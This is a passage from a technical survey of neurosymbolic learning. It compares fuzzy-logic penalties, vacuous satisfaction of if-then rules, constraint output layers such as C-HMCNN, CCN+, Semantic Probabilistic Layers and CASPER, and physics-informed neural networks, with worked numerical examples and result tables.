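Under the Gödel reading, training corrects only one output at a time. With red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, it lowers green and leaves red alone. If red had been 0.59, it would have lowered red instead. For a rule about a thousand frames, training uses only the frame with the lowest truth value. If that frame shows a broken traffic light with both colours on, the entire correction goes to a case the network got right.

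Training can also get stuck. Van Krieken and colleagues give the example "(A or B) and (not A, or C)", with A at 0.4, B at 0.2 and C at 0.1. The gradient raises A to 0.5, then lowers it again, and never changes B or C, though one of them has to rise to satisfy the formula. Their optimiser fully satisfied it from only 88.8% of random starting points.

The Łukasiewicz reading has large regions with no gradient. It gives "not both" a truth of 1 whenever the two outputs add up to 1 or less, so red 0.5 and green 0.5 fully satisfy the rule. That is reasonable for an image in which glare hides which of the two lights is on, but an untrained network may give the same outputs, and the penalty won't correct it either.

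The opposite problem arises when both statements should be true. Fischer and colleagues give the example of two values that should both be 1 but start at 0.2. Their Łukasiewicz truth is 0, and small changes leave it at 0, so training can't begin. The DL2 loss is 1.6, and its gradient raises both values. Long rules make the problem worse. When a statement must hold for all 100 frames, the Łukasiewicz formula has a nonzero gradient only if the average truth exceeds 0.99.

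Under the product reading, if "A" has a truth of 0.8, "A and A" has a truth of 0.64. Łukasiewicz also gives a different value, 0.6, while Gödel gives 0.8. The penalty under the product reading therefore depends on how a rule is written. In the traffic-light example, "red is off or green is off" has a truth of 0.52, while the equivalent "red is off, or red is on and green is off" has a truth of 0.456, although the semantic loss is the same for both.

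Products also give weak corrections where strong ones are needed. If A and B should both be true but each has a truth value of 0.1, the gradient for each is only 0.1. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and raises each gradient to 1/0.1 = 10. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) recommends this logarithmic version as the most effective way to compute "for all".

### Empty satisfaction

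These penalties have a more serious defect when applied to if-then rules, the form in which most work in the field expresses its knowledge, according to Giunchiglia and colleagues. As with the semantic loss, a network can satisfy "if there is a pedestrian, stop" without learning to stop, by no longer detecting pedestrians.

Suppose "pedestrian" is at 0.9 and "stop" at 0.3. Under the formula 1 − a + ab, the rule has a truth of 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37. Its gradient with respect to b is a, or 0.9, so training raises "stop". Its gradient with respect to a is b − 1, or −0.7, so training also lowers "pedestrian", almost as strongly. Other readings of "if … then" divide the correction differently:

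| Reading | Formula | Truth | Gradient for "pedestrian" | Gradient for "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.37 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.40 | −1 | 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, b) | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Gödel | b if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Goguen | b/a if a > b, otherwise 1 | 0.33 | −0.37 | 1.11 |

The result depends on whether the two starting degrees add up to more than 1. If training changed the degrees directly, in tiny steps along the product gradient, "stop" would rise from 0.3 to 1 while "pedestrian" fell from 0.9 to 0.57. If "pedestrian" started at 0.6 instead, it would fall to 0 while "stop" rose only to 0.64. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) proves that every formula built from "not A, or B" treats a rise in B exactly like a fall in A once A's degree is swapped with one minus B's degree, so nothing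 in the formula marks "stop" as the part to correct.

The correction to the "if" part is often right, so blocking it may not help. Van Krieken and colleagues explain this with the rule "all ravens are black". If a network labels an object as a raven but not black, the object probably isn't a raven, since the world contains far more non-black things than ravens. Likewise, most frames of a drive contain no pedestrian, and some reported pedestrians will be false alarms. The Gödel formula never lowers the "if" part, so it can't correct a false alarm. With "pedestrian" at 0.1 and "stop" at 0, it raises "stop" at full strength even though, by the network's estimate, the road is probably clear.

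A network that never reports a pedestrian complies with the rule in every frame, so measuring compliance can't reveal the problem. Flinkow and colleagues therefore also count how often the rule's "if" part is false.

### The logics side by side

Researchers define these logics in different notations and with varying rigour, which makes them hard to compare. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) proposes a common language for them. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that only the fuzzy logics have a proof theory, while the others, including DL2, originated in machine learning.

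Fair experiments are also difficult. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that the penalty's weight was hard to tune and strongly affected the results. Their 2024 version of the comparison adjusts this weight automatically during training and adds a DL2-style search for violations. It measures compliance on randomly altered test images and on the worst altered images the search finds.

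For a rule without an "if" part, the choice of logic made little difference. The test used images of German traffic signs, divided into six groups such as speed limits and danger signs. The rule required the combined probability of each group to be at most 2% or at least 98%, so that a misclassified sign would still be put in the right group. Training with the rule raised worst-case compliance from 63.6% to 88.6% with DL2 and to between 92.8% and 94.2% with the fuzzy logics. Accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the original 98.7%.

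If-then rules gave very different results. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used ten rules, one for each class, such as "if the probability of 'cat' is at least 0.1, 'dog' must be at least as probable as 'frog'".

| Training | Accuracy | Compliance, random changes | Compliance, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 62.8% | 65.0% | 37.0% |
| DL2 | 65.5% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
| Gödel | 58.9% | 65.1% | 86.1% |
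| Goguen | 52.5% | 97.7% | 79.7% |
| Łukasiewicz | 18.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| Kleene-Dienes | 13.9% | 99.4% | 21.8% |
| Product | 13.1% | 99.9% | 13.3% |

Guessing among ten classes gives about 10% accuracy, so the last three networks had become almost useless as classifiers, although they complied nearly perfectly under random changes. Flinkow and colleagues attribute this to empty satisfaction. The networks lowered the probability of "cat" even for pictures of cats.

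In the Gödel row, the worst images found comply more often than random ones, which should not happen. The search probably failed on many images, so the 86.1% is likely too high. Finding no violation doesn't prove that none exists, and in a separate experiment a formal verifier confirmed far fewer cases than expected from the search results.

Accuracy doesn't always reveal empty satisfaction either. In a test on handwritten digits, one rule applied when the network put at least 60% of its probability on even digits, and a matching rule covered odd digits. Each "if" part should be false about half the time. Under the product and Łukasiewicz readings, one was false for every image and the other for none, yet worst-case compliance was 99.9% and accuracy stayed at about 91%. Even under the Gödel reading, both "if" parts were false in more than 94% of cases. The Gödel formula never lowers an "if"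 part directly, but the digit probabilities add up to 1, so raising some lowers others.

These results weaken several theoretical arguments for choosing a logic. In Flinkow and colleagues' analysis, only the product formula has gradients that closely follow both classical ways of reasoning with an if-then rule (inferring "stop" from "pedestrian", and "no pedestrian" from "don't stop"), yet it had the lowest accuracy in the table. Łukasiewicz logic preserves the laws of classical logic best, with an average truth of 0.93 across a set of statements that should always be true, compared with 0.60 for Gödel logic, but it still lost most of its accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues conclude that strong gradients matter more than such properties, and that no logic is best for every task.

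A later comparison supports the second conclusion. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained networks on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. Averaged over ten runs, the networks recognised 91.7% of digits with the product reading, 87.5% with Łukasiewicz and 82.9% with Gödel. The product did best here, perhaps because every pair came with a known sum, which gave the networks fewer ways to satisfy the rules vacuously.

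### Attempts to prevent empty satisfaction

Van Krieken and colleagues proposed passing the truth of the if-then rule through an S-shaped curve. This multiplies both gradients by the same factor, so the balance between "pedestrian" and "stop" within a frame stays the same, but the relative weight of different frames changes. If "pedestrian" and "stop" are both at 0.1, the plain product formula still pushes "pedestrian" down with a gradient of −0.9. The curved version, at the recommended steepness, reduces this to about −0.2, so the many frames without pedestrians have less influence. Van Krieken and colleagues report that their best results came from mixing formulas from different logics, although the usual logical laws then no longer hold. In the CIFAR-10 test by Flinkow and colleagues, the curved formula reached only 16.1% accuracy, hardly better than the plain one.

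*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) replaces the fuzzy penalty with a loss defined on probability distributions. It reports better compliance and generalisation, and claims to avoid empty satisfaction "at large". It does not establish when its choice of target distribution works well.

Takemura and Inoue tested this method and several others on a task designed to encourage empty satisfaction. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can learn what a 6 looks like from this rule, or it can satisfy the rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9.

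Their own method, differentiable logic programming, treats a violation as a separate statement. For the stopping rule, this would be "there is a violation if there is a pedestrian and the car does not stop". A matrix records which statements belong to which rule, and the program trains the network as if every example were labelled "no violation". The table shows results on MNIST digits. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, so a high figure in the last column is a sign of empty satisfaction.

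| Method | Accuracy, all digits | 6s recognised | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.4% | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 60.5% | 7.8% | 99.6% |
| Semantic loss | 76.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Loss on distributions | 83.5% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0% | 97.7% | 35.0% |
| Differentiable logic programming | 96.7% | 92.3% | 77.7% |

Only the last two methods learned the missing digit. DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, did slightly better than the new one and didn't suppress the 9s. The new method still failed to classify more than three quarters of the upside-down 6s as 9s, so it reduced empty satisfaction without eliminating it. When 9 was the missing digit, the new method recognised 65.6% of the 9s, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog. On USPS, another digit dataset, the new method recognised 42.4% of missing 6s and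 19.4% of missing 9s.

It is also unclear why the method works. On the pedestrian frame, the violation has a truth of 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, and its gradient lowers "pedestrian" as strongly as it raises "stop". Takemura and Inoue attribute the method's success to the direct link between each network output and one logical statement. But NeurASP, another system with such a link, recognised none of the missing 6s, so they conclude that how the network is optimised must also matter. They have tested the method only on digit images, with rules that contain no "for all" or "there exists".

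## Output layers that exclude forbidden answers

A penalty can make violations rare, but it applies only during training. A constraint layer is a fixed calculation between the network and its final answer, and it runs on every input, including those the network receives after training.

### A maximum that keeps sharks among the fish

The simplest case is a class hierarchy, with rules such as "every shark is a fish". *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) presents a system for such rules called C-HMCNN. An ordinary network first gives every class a score between 0 and 1. An output layer then replaces each class's score with the largest score among that class and all its subclasses. If the network gives "shark" 0.7 and "fish" 0.4, the layer leaves "shark" at 0.7 and raises "fish" to 0.7. Without the layer, a cut-off of 0.5 would label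 the input a shark but not a fish.

If all classes share one cut-off, the layer can never predict "shark" without also predicting "fish". Every subclass of "shark" is also a subclass of "fish", so the maximum for fish is taken over all the scores used for shark, and possibly more. The fish score therefore can't be smaller than the shark score, and if the shark score reaches the cut-off, so does the fish score. This is true whatever the weights, training data or input, so it also holds for photographs unlike any in the training set. With separate cut-offs of 0.6 for shark and 0.8 for fish, however, scores of 0.7 for both would break the rule.

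A layer could also enforce the rule by lowering shark to min(0.7, 0.4) = 0.4, as several earlier systems did after training. The better choice depends on which score was wrong. If the photograph shows a diver, the low fish score was correct, and taking the maximum adds a second error by raising it to 0.7.

### Training with the layer attached

Gradients can pass through a maximum, so designers can train the network with the layer in place. But the usual cross-entropy loss can then raise the score of a wrong answer. Suppose the photograph shows a trout and the network gives shark 0.3 and fish 0.1. The layer outputs 0.3 for both. The fish output should be higher, but it currently comes from the shark score. The loss gradient is −1.9 for the shark score and 0 for the network's own fish score, so training raises the shark score for a photograph of a trout.

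Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss to prevent this. When a class is truly present, their loss takes the maximum only over subclasses that are also truly present. For the trout, the fish part of the loss becomes −ln 0.1 instead of −ln 0.3, and the gradients become 1.4 for shark and −10 for fish, so training lowers the shark score and raises the fish score. The correction matters more in deep hierarchies. Under the usual loss, if a wrong class has ten correct ancestors and outscores them all, training lowers its score only when that score is above 10/11 (about 0.91).

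The C-HMCNN experiments measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when a model finds all the right labels and adds no wrong ones. On an artificial task with nine classes, the new loss raised the average area from 0.938 to 0.974. The comparison with earlier systems used 20 real datasets, most of them about gene functions, and C-HMCNN beat all of those systems on 17.

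C-HMCNN also did better than a network that received its correction only after training, by between 0.003 and 0.029 on all eight gene datasets used for this comparison. This suggests that training with the layer helps, but the corrections themselves also differed. The one applied after training lowered the subclass's score, while C-HMCNN raises the score of the class above it.

### General rules and the order of the outputs

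*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021), by the same two researchers, extends the method to rules with several conditions, some of them negated. This system, CCN, requires a stratified set of rules (Giunchiglia and colleagues' survey), which roughly means that no label may depend on its own negation, even through a chain of other labels.

Its successor CCN+ handles any propositional rule, meaning any combination of "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" over yes-or-no outputs. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026), a paper about a newer layer, explains that CCN+ clamps each output to an interval. The designer chooses an order for the outputs, and the outputs already settled determine the interval for the next one.

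In the traffic light example, red has a score of 0.8, green has 0.6, and the rule is that they can't both be on. If red comes first, it stays at 0.8, and green can be at most 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If green comes first, it stays at 0.6 and red drops to 0.4. Both results satisfy the rule, but in the second case the car reports a green light even though the network gave red the higher score.

Setting the outputs in a fixed order can also leave a later output with no valid value. Suppose the rules are "if there is a pedestrian, stop" and "if you stop, don't accelerate", and the layer sets "pedestrian" first, then "accelerate", then "stop". If "pedestrian" is 0.9 and "accelerate" is 0.7, the first rule requires "stop" to be at least 0.9 and the second requires it to be at most 0.3, so no value satisfies both.

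A compile step that runs once before training prevents this. It goes through the outputs from last to first and combines rules that could require conflicting values for the same output. Here it combines the two rules about "stop" into a new one, "if there is a pedestrian, don't accelerate". Logicians call this way of combining rules resolution. When the layer reaches "accelerate", the new rule lowers it to 0.1, and "stop" can then be 0.9.

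### Removing forbidden combinations

Clamping settles one output at a time. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, work with the probabilities of whole combinations instead. If q(y) is the network's probability for the combination y, and c(y) is 1 for admissible combinations and 0 for the rest, their layer outputs

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z,

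where Z is the total probability of the admissible combinations. For the traffic light, the layer deletes the 0.48 on "both on" and divides the other probabilities by Z = 0.52.

| Red | Green | Network | After the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.48 | 0 |
| on | off | 0.32 | 0.615 |
| off | on | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| off | off | 0.08 | 0.154 |

The most probable combination is now "red on, green off", and no ordering of the outputs affects this result.

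The semantic loss is −ln Z, with the same Z, but the two methods train the network differently. If the label is "only red", the loss after the layer is −ln 0.615 = 0.49, which is the ordinary loss of 1.14 *minus* the semantic loss of 0.65. The gradient for the sum inside the red neuron is 0.615 − 1 = −0.385, compared with −0.2 for the ordinary loss alone, so training with the layer raises red more strongly, whereas the semantic loss alone would lower it.

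A network trained this way doesn't have to learn to avoid forbidden combinations, because the layer removes them. It can even assign a forbidden combination high probability as a way to reach a good estimate. In the earlier image, glare hides which of the two lights is on. If the network gives both lights 0.99, the layer turns this into 49.7% for "only red", 49.7% for "only green" and 0.5% for "neither", which is close to the right estimate. Without the layer, the same network would assign 98% probability to both lights being on.

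The simplest choice for q treats the outputs as independent. Ahmed and colleagues also use mixtures of independent models, or larger circuits, to represent more complicated dependencies between outputs. Like the semantic loss, the layer needs the constraint compiled into a circuit. It also needs q as a second circuit with a matching structure. Computing Z then takes time at most proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. In the worst case the compiled circuit is exponentially larger than the constraint, though Ahmed and colleagues say that real constraints usually have enough repeated structure to keep it compact.

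MultiplexNet avoids this kind of circuit by requiring the constraint to be written as a list of alternatives, such as "red is off, or green is off". For each alternative, the network produces a separate output that always satisfies it, and learns how much weight to give each one. This works well when the list is short, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that their own path-finding constraint would need trillions of entries.

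### A valid answer can still be wrong

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the path and sushi-ranking tests that Xu and colleagues had used for the semantic loss. They also included a version of the semantic loss with an entropy term that rewards decisive predictions.

| Method | Valid paths | Correct paths | Valid rankings | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
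| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Semantic loss with entropy term | 91.6% | 30.1% | 96.0% | 18.2% |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% |

With the layer, every predicted ranking is valid, but almost four in five are wrong. The share of valid rankings rose from 96% to 100%, while the share of correct ones rose by less than three percentage points. The gap between valid and correct answers is even wider for predicting gene functions, where a model chooses among hundreds of labels. C-HMCNN and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer both always obey the label hierarchy, but on eight such datasets C-HMCNN got the full set of labels right for only 1.4% to 5.4% of test examples, and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer for 1.9% to 8.0%.

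We can predict when adding a layer to a trained network could do harm. All the layers described here except MultiplexNet, which changes the network's outputs, can leave an already admissible answer unchanged. If the rules are true of the data, every fully correct answer is admissible, so the layer changes only answers that already contained an error. The share of fully correct answers can't fall, but the share of correct *single* outputs can, as with the diver who became both a shark and a fish. If the rules are sometimes false, the layer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

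### CASPER: the nearest allowed answer

Many outputs are a choice among several values, such as a colour or a position on a map. CCN+ represents a choice among ten values as ten yes-or-no outputs, which becomes slow for large problems. CASPER, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, treats the choice as one variable and searches for the smallest change to the network's probabilities that makes an allowed value the most probable.

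In their example, the network classifies the colour of a shape and a rule says that the shape is always yellow. The network gives yellow 0.3 and the two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER then proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the allowed value with the highest probability. Here only yellow is allowed.
2. It finds every other value whose probability is at least as high as yellow's, up to a small margin of 0.01. Only the colour at 0.5 qualifies.
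3. It gives yellow the average of these probabilities plus half the margin, (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405, and sets the rival 0.01 lower, at 0.395.
4. It leaves the third colour at 0.2.

The result, 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, still adds up to 1, and yellow is now the most probable colour.

This formula is a shortcut that sometimes changes the probabilities more than necessary. If the network gives the allowed colour 0.1 and the others 0.7 and 0.2, the smallest change is to average 0.1 and 0.7 and leave 0.2 alone. The shortcut averages all three, because 0.2 also exceeds 0.1. Konathala and colleagues prove that both versions always select the same value, even when their probabilities differ. The shortcut is faster on graphics processors because it avoids a sorting step.

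For several variables, CASPER compiles the rules in much the same way as CCN+, but with sets of values. Suppose one rule allows only "stop" when there is a pedestrian, and another allows only "slow" or "go" when the light is green. The two sets have no value in common, so the compiler adds a rule that there can't be both a pedestrian and a green light. The layer then sets the variables in order. For each one, it looks up the values the rules still allow, keeps the network's top prediction if it is among them, and otherwise applies the calculation above. The added rules ensure that at least one value is always allowed.

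In this example, the layer can replace a correct detection with a false one to guarantee an admissible output. If the network correctly detects both a pedestrian and a green light, and the pedestrian comes first in the order, the layer changes the light to "not green" because the two rules can't both be followed on such a street.

The order affects the answer here too. In another example from the paper, every yellow shape must be a circle. Suppose the network gives yellow a probability of 0.51, red 0.49 and square 0.99. If CASPER decides colour first, it picks yellow and must then pick a circle, despite the strong evidence for a square. If it decides shape first, it picks a red square. A Semantic Probabilistic Layer would pick the red square in either case because it compares whole combinations, a step CASPER omits to save time.

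Compilation can still be expensive. With r rules and n variables of up to k values each, the time grows at most in proportion to

(r + n) · k^(w+1),

where w is the *conflict width*. This is the largest number of earlier variables that share a rule with any one variable, counting the rules that the compiler adds. With ten values per variable, the factor k^(w+1) is 100 for a width of 1 and 100 billion for a width of 10. Unless P = NP, no compiler can handle every set of rules in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, because compiling also reveals whether the rules can all be satisfied at once, which is an NP-complete problem.

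### The Warcraft path experiment

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on maps from the strategy game *Warcraft II*. The network receives an image of a map and has to predict the path from the top-left to the bottom-right corner with the lowest total weight. Each grass tile has a weight of 0.8, each forest tile 5.3 and each water tile 9.2, but the network isn't given these weights. A path is valid if it is connected, stays on the map and reaches the goal. A valid path is optimal if its total weight is as low as possible. The researchers used 10,000 maps for training and 1,000 for testing, averaged five runs, and stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example.

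The researchers stated the rules in a way that made compilation easy. Each variable is the position at one step, and each position has to be next to the previous one, except that a path which has reached the goal stays there. Each variable therefore shares rules only with its neighbours in the sequence, so the conflict width is 1. A rule against visiting the same tile twice would have linked every step to all earlier ones, so they left it out and removed any loops from the finished path.

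The comparison included three approximate methods, Scallop, DeepSoftLog and CTSketch, which use the rules in training but don't guarantee valid paths.

| Method | 12×12: valid | 12×12: optimal | 30×30: valid | 30×30: optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | timed out | timed out |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
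| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, added after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER, without its extra penalty | 100% | 77.5% | 100% | 11.0% |

On the small maps, CASPER raised the share of valid paths from 62.5% to 100% and the share of optimal paths from 59.7% to 78.7%. One pass through the training data took 12 seconds, compared with 203 for CCN+. On the large maps, all its paths were valid but only 12.1% were optimal. However, 40.5% of all its paths were at most 10% worse than the best one, compared with 6.1% for the network alone.

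The results probably differ between the two map sizes because the network made many more errors on the large maps. The network alone got 98.3% of the connections between neighbouring tiles right on the small maps and 97.5% on the large ones. Since a small map has 264 such connections and a large one has 1,740, the average number of errors per map rises from between four and five to more than 40. A layer can turn an almost correct path into the best one, but when dozens of connections are wrong, it mostly turns an invalid path into a valid one that isn't the best. CASPER's share of correct connections was slightly lower than the network's on both map sizes.

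Semantic Probabilistic Layers timed out even on the small maps, but that test used only one way of writing the rules and one time limit. Ahmed and colleagues had already used the layers on 12×12 Warcraft maps, where they produced only valid paths and matched the reference path exactly in 78.2% of cases. CASPER matched it in 73.9%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Ahmed and colleagues stated the constraint differently and limited the length of the paths. The case for CASPER is stronger on the 30×30 maps, where no other method with a guarantee finished.

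### Where the benefit comes from

The last three rows of the table separate the effect of using the layer from the effect of training with it. Adding CASPER to a network trained without it gave 78.3% optimal paths on the small maps, 0.4 points less than the full method. Results for the added layer varied by about 0.8 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Training with the layer and then removing it gave 57.8%, slightly below the network that never had the rules. Nearly all the benefit on this task therefore came from correcting the final answer, and training with the layer seems to have taught the network very little about the rules. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern with the "A but B" rule for film reviews.

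Part of the reason may be that CASPER weakens its own training signal. In the yellow example, the layer would have produced the same 0.405 and 0.395 if the network had given 0.35 and 0.45 instead of 0.3 and 0.5. A loss computed after the layer is the same in both cases, so it provides no gradient that would make the network prefer yellow over its rival. Konathala and colleagues restore this gradient by adding a penalty on the distance between the probabilities before and after the layer. Without the penalty, training with the layer gave 77.5% optimal paths, less than adding the layer after training. They call the improvement from the penalty consistent, but on the large maps it was 1.1 points, about as much as the results varied between runs.

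One task isn't enough to settle whether training with a constraint layer is worthwhile in general. The Warcraft network had 10,000 labelled examples, and every label was a valid path, so it could learn much of what the rules contain from the labels. Training with the rules might add more when labels are few, as it did for the semantic loss with 100 labelled digits. C-HMCNN's results also suggest a benefit from training, but that comparison is confounded, as described above. The Warcraft results do show that a gain in accuracy from a constraint layer isn't evidence that the network has learned the rule, which has to be tested with the layer removed.

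The guarantee is also less useful on tasks where valid answers are easy to produce. Konathala and colleagues tested networks that read handwritten digits and give their sum, with the rule that the sum must match the digits as the network read them. CASPER always followed the rule, but its answer was correct in 84.5% of cases with 16 digits and 2.4% with 1,024. CTSketch, which reads the digits and then adds them up, also always followed the rule and was correct in 82.4% and 2.3% of cases. More digits give more chances of a misreading, and a single misreading is usually enough to make the total wrong. The rule can't be used to identify which digit was misread.

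### The layers compared

All five layers guarantee compliance, but they define it slightly differently, and they vary more in the rules they accept and what they cost.

| Layer | What it guarantees | Constraints | Main cost | Retraining needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-HMCNN | No subclass without its parent class, at any shared cut-off | Class hierarchies | One maximum per class | No, but its own loss improved results |
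| CCN+ | Yes-or-no outputs satisfy all rules | Propositional rules | Compilation, and one output per possible value | No |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | Forbidden combinations have probability zero | Propositional rules | Circuit size, exponential in the worst case | Only for the versions with a richer q |
| MultiplexNet | Every output satisfies one of the listed alternatives | Lists of alternatives | One set of outputs per alternative | Yes |
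| CASPER | The top-ranked values together satisfy all rules | Rules over choices among several values | Compilation, exponential in the conflict width | No, with little loss on Warcraft |

"No" in the last column refers only to compliance, because the accuracy of a layer added afterwards depends on the network beneath it. Every guarantee assumes that all the rules can hold at once. CASPER's compiler checks this before training. CASPER can't handle limits on continuous quantities, such as a braking distance, and Konathala and colleagues say that supporting them would require redesigning the projection.

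## Knowledge stated as equations, limits and trends

CASPER and the other layers for logical rules choose among fixed values, but much of what engineers and doctors know is about continuous quantities. They may know an equation that governs a flow, a limit on the power two motors can share, or a risk factor that never makes a patient safer. As with logical rules, designers can build this knowledge in as a penalty or as a guarantee.

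### An equation as a penalty

A differential equation relates a quantity to the rates at which it changes. The convection equation describes a pattern carried along at a constant speed β, such as a ripple on a steady stream:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0.

Here u is the height of the ripple at position x and time t, and the two terms contain its rates of change in time and position. In the standard test, the ripple starts as sin x on a loop of length 2π, and the exact solution is sin(x − βt).

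A physics-informed neural network takes x and t as inputs and outputs an estimate û of the height. According to *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022), Dissanayake and Phan-Thien pioneered the idea, and Raissi and colleagues later gave it its name. A network is a formula, so a program can compute its derivatives exactly and insert them into the left-hand side of the equation. The result is called the residual, and it is zero wherever û obeys the equation. Training minimises the sum of three averages:

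- (û(x, 0) − sin x)², over points at the start time;
- λ(∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x)², over points sampled from the whole range of x and t;
- (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))², which makes the two ends of the loop meet.

None of these terms needs a measurement of u after the start, which makes the method attractive where measurements are scarce. Suppose β is 50 and the network outputs the stationary wave sin x. Its rate of change in time is 0 and its rate of change in position is cos x, so the residual at x = 0 is 50 and its square is 2,500. If the network instead outputs zero everywhere, the residual is zero and only the first term is nonzero, with an average of 0.5.

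In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) showed that such networks fail on this equation once the ripple moves fast. They measured the relative error, which is 100% for a network that always outputs zero, and averaged it over at least ten runs.

| Speed β | Ordinary training | Training with gradually rising speed |
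|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75.0% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 89.7% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96.1% | 5.3% |

The last column comes from a curriculum: they trained the network on the equation with a low speed, then used its weights as the starting point for a higher one. Because the same architecture reached a good solution this way, they concluded that the network could represent the answer but ordinary training failed to find it. Changing the weight λ did not solve the problem, because a larger weight made the loss harder to minimise and a smaller one gave solutions that broke the equation. On a second equation, for a chemical reaction with diffusion, ordinary training gave errors of 51% to 96%. Solving it in short time segments, each starting from the end of the previous one, reduced the errors to between 1% and 3%.

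### Why a small residual can accompany a wrong answer

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributes the failures to training that stops too early. The usual optimiser stops when its progress falls below about 10⁻⁷, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so the proposed remedy is 64-bit arithmetic.

Andersen and Matsubara (2026) argue in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* that training often succeeds, but only at the sampled points. For example, suppose the sampled times are 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., and the network outputs g(t) · sin(x − 50t), where g falls smoothly from 1 to 0 between the first two sampled times and then stays at 0. The residual is g′(t) · sin(x − 50t), where g′ is the slope of g. If g is flat at both ends of its fall, the residual is zero at every sampled time. The training loss is then exactly zero, although the output is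 zero from t = 0.01 onward and the relative error is close to 100%.

Andersen and Matsubara found a similar pattern in trained networks. The residual dipped at the sampled points and rose between them, and the loss on fresh points stayed high while the training loss fell. For an equation describing waves, 64-bit training succeeded with 10,201 sampled points but failed with 144. Adding a penalty on the slope of the residual made it succeed with 144. With both remedies, they report errors more than ten times smaller than the best earlier methods on four test equations. But the slope penalty also applies only at sampled points, so it gives no guarantee between them.

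He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, tested two remedies under matched conditions and counted a relative error below 5% as a success. At β = 50, a plain network succeeded from none of five random starts in 32-bit arithmetic and from one in 64-bit. A network that processes time as a sequence succeeded from none at either precision. With an added alignment term, which penalises differing predictions for the same point in overlapping sequences, it succeeded from two starts in 32-bit and three in 64-bit.

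Precision had a larger effect than these counts show, because three of the plain network's four failures in 64-bit had errors of only 5% to 8%, while every start in 32-bit had an error of at least 80%. But from one start, 64-bit arithmetic raised the aligned network's error from 5% to 129%. Because results vary so much between starts, a single good run is weak evidence that a remedy works. *PhysicsFormer* (2026) reports a relative error of about 0.001% at the same speed, using another architecture that He and Yuan did not test.

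All these remedies affect how well the network trains, but the equation remains a penalty. Krishnapriyan and colleagues stress that this matters in practice, because a simulation that only approximately conserves energy may behave qualitatively differently from the real system.

### Moving a prediction to the nearest allowed point

Linear limits are easier to guarantee. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are the shares of a battery's maximum power that a network assigns to two motors, so y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1. If the network predicts (0.8, 0.6), the total is 0.4 too high. The shortest way back to the limit lowers both shares equally, which gives (0.6, 0.4). This operation is called projection. For a limit written as a · y ≤ b, the formula for a prediction ŷ that breaks it is

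y = ŷ − a(a · ŷ − b)/‖a‖².

Here a is (1, 1), b is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 0.4/2 = 0.2 from each share. A prediction already within the limit does not change.

If the right answer respects the linear limits, projecting a prediction onto them never increases its straight-line distance from that answer. The layers for logical rules lack this guarantee. For a right answer of (0.8, 0.2), projection reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.28. A single output can still get worse, as y₁ does in this example, moving from exactly right to 0.2 too low.

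Training through a projection also loses information, much as it does with CASPER. The prediction (0.9, 0.7) also projects to (0.6, 0.4), so a loss computed after the projection does not penalize its excessive total.

### CAffNet: limits that change with the input

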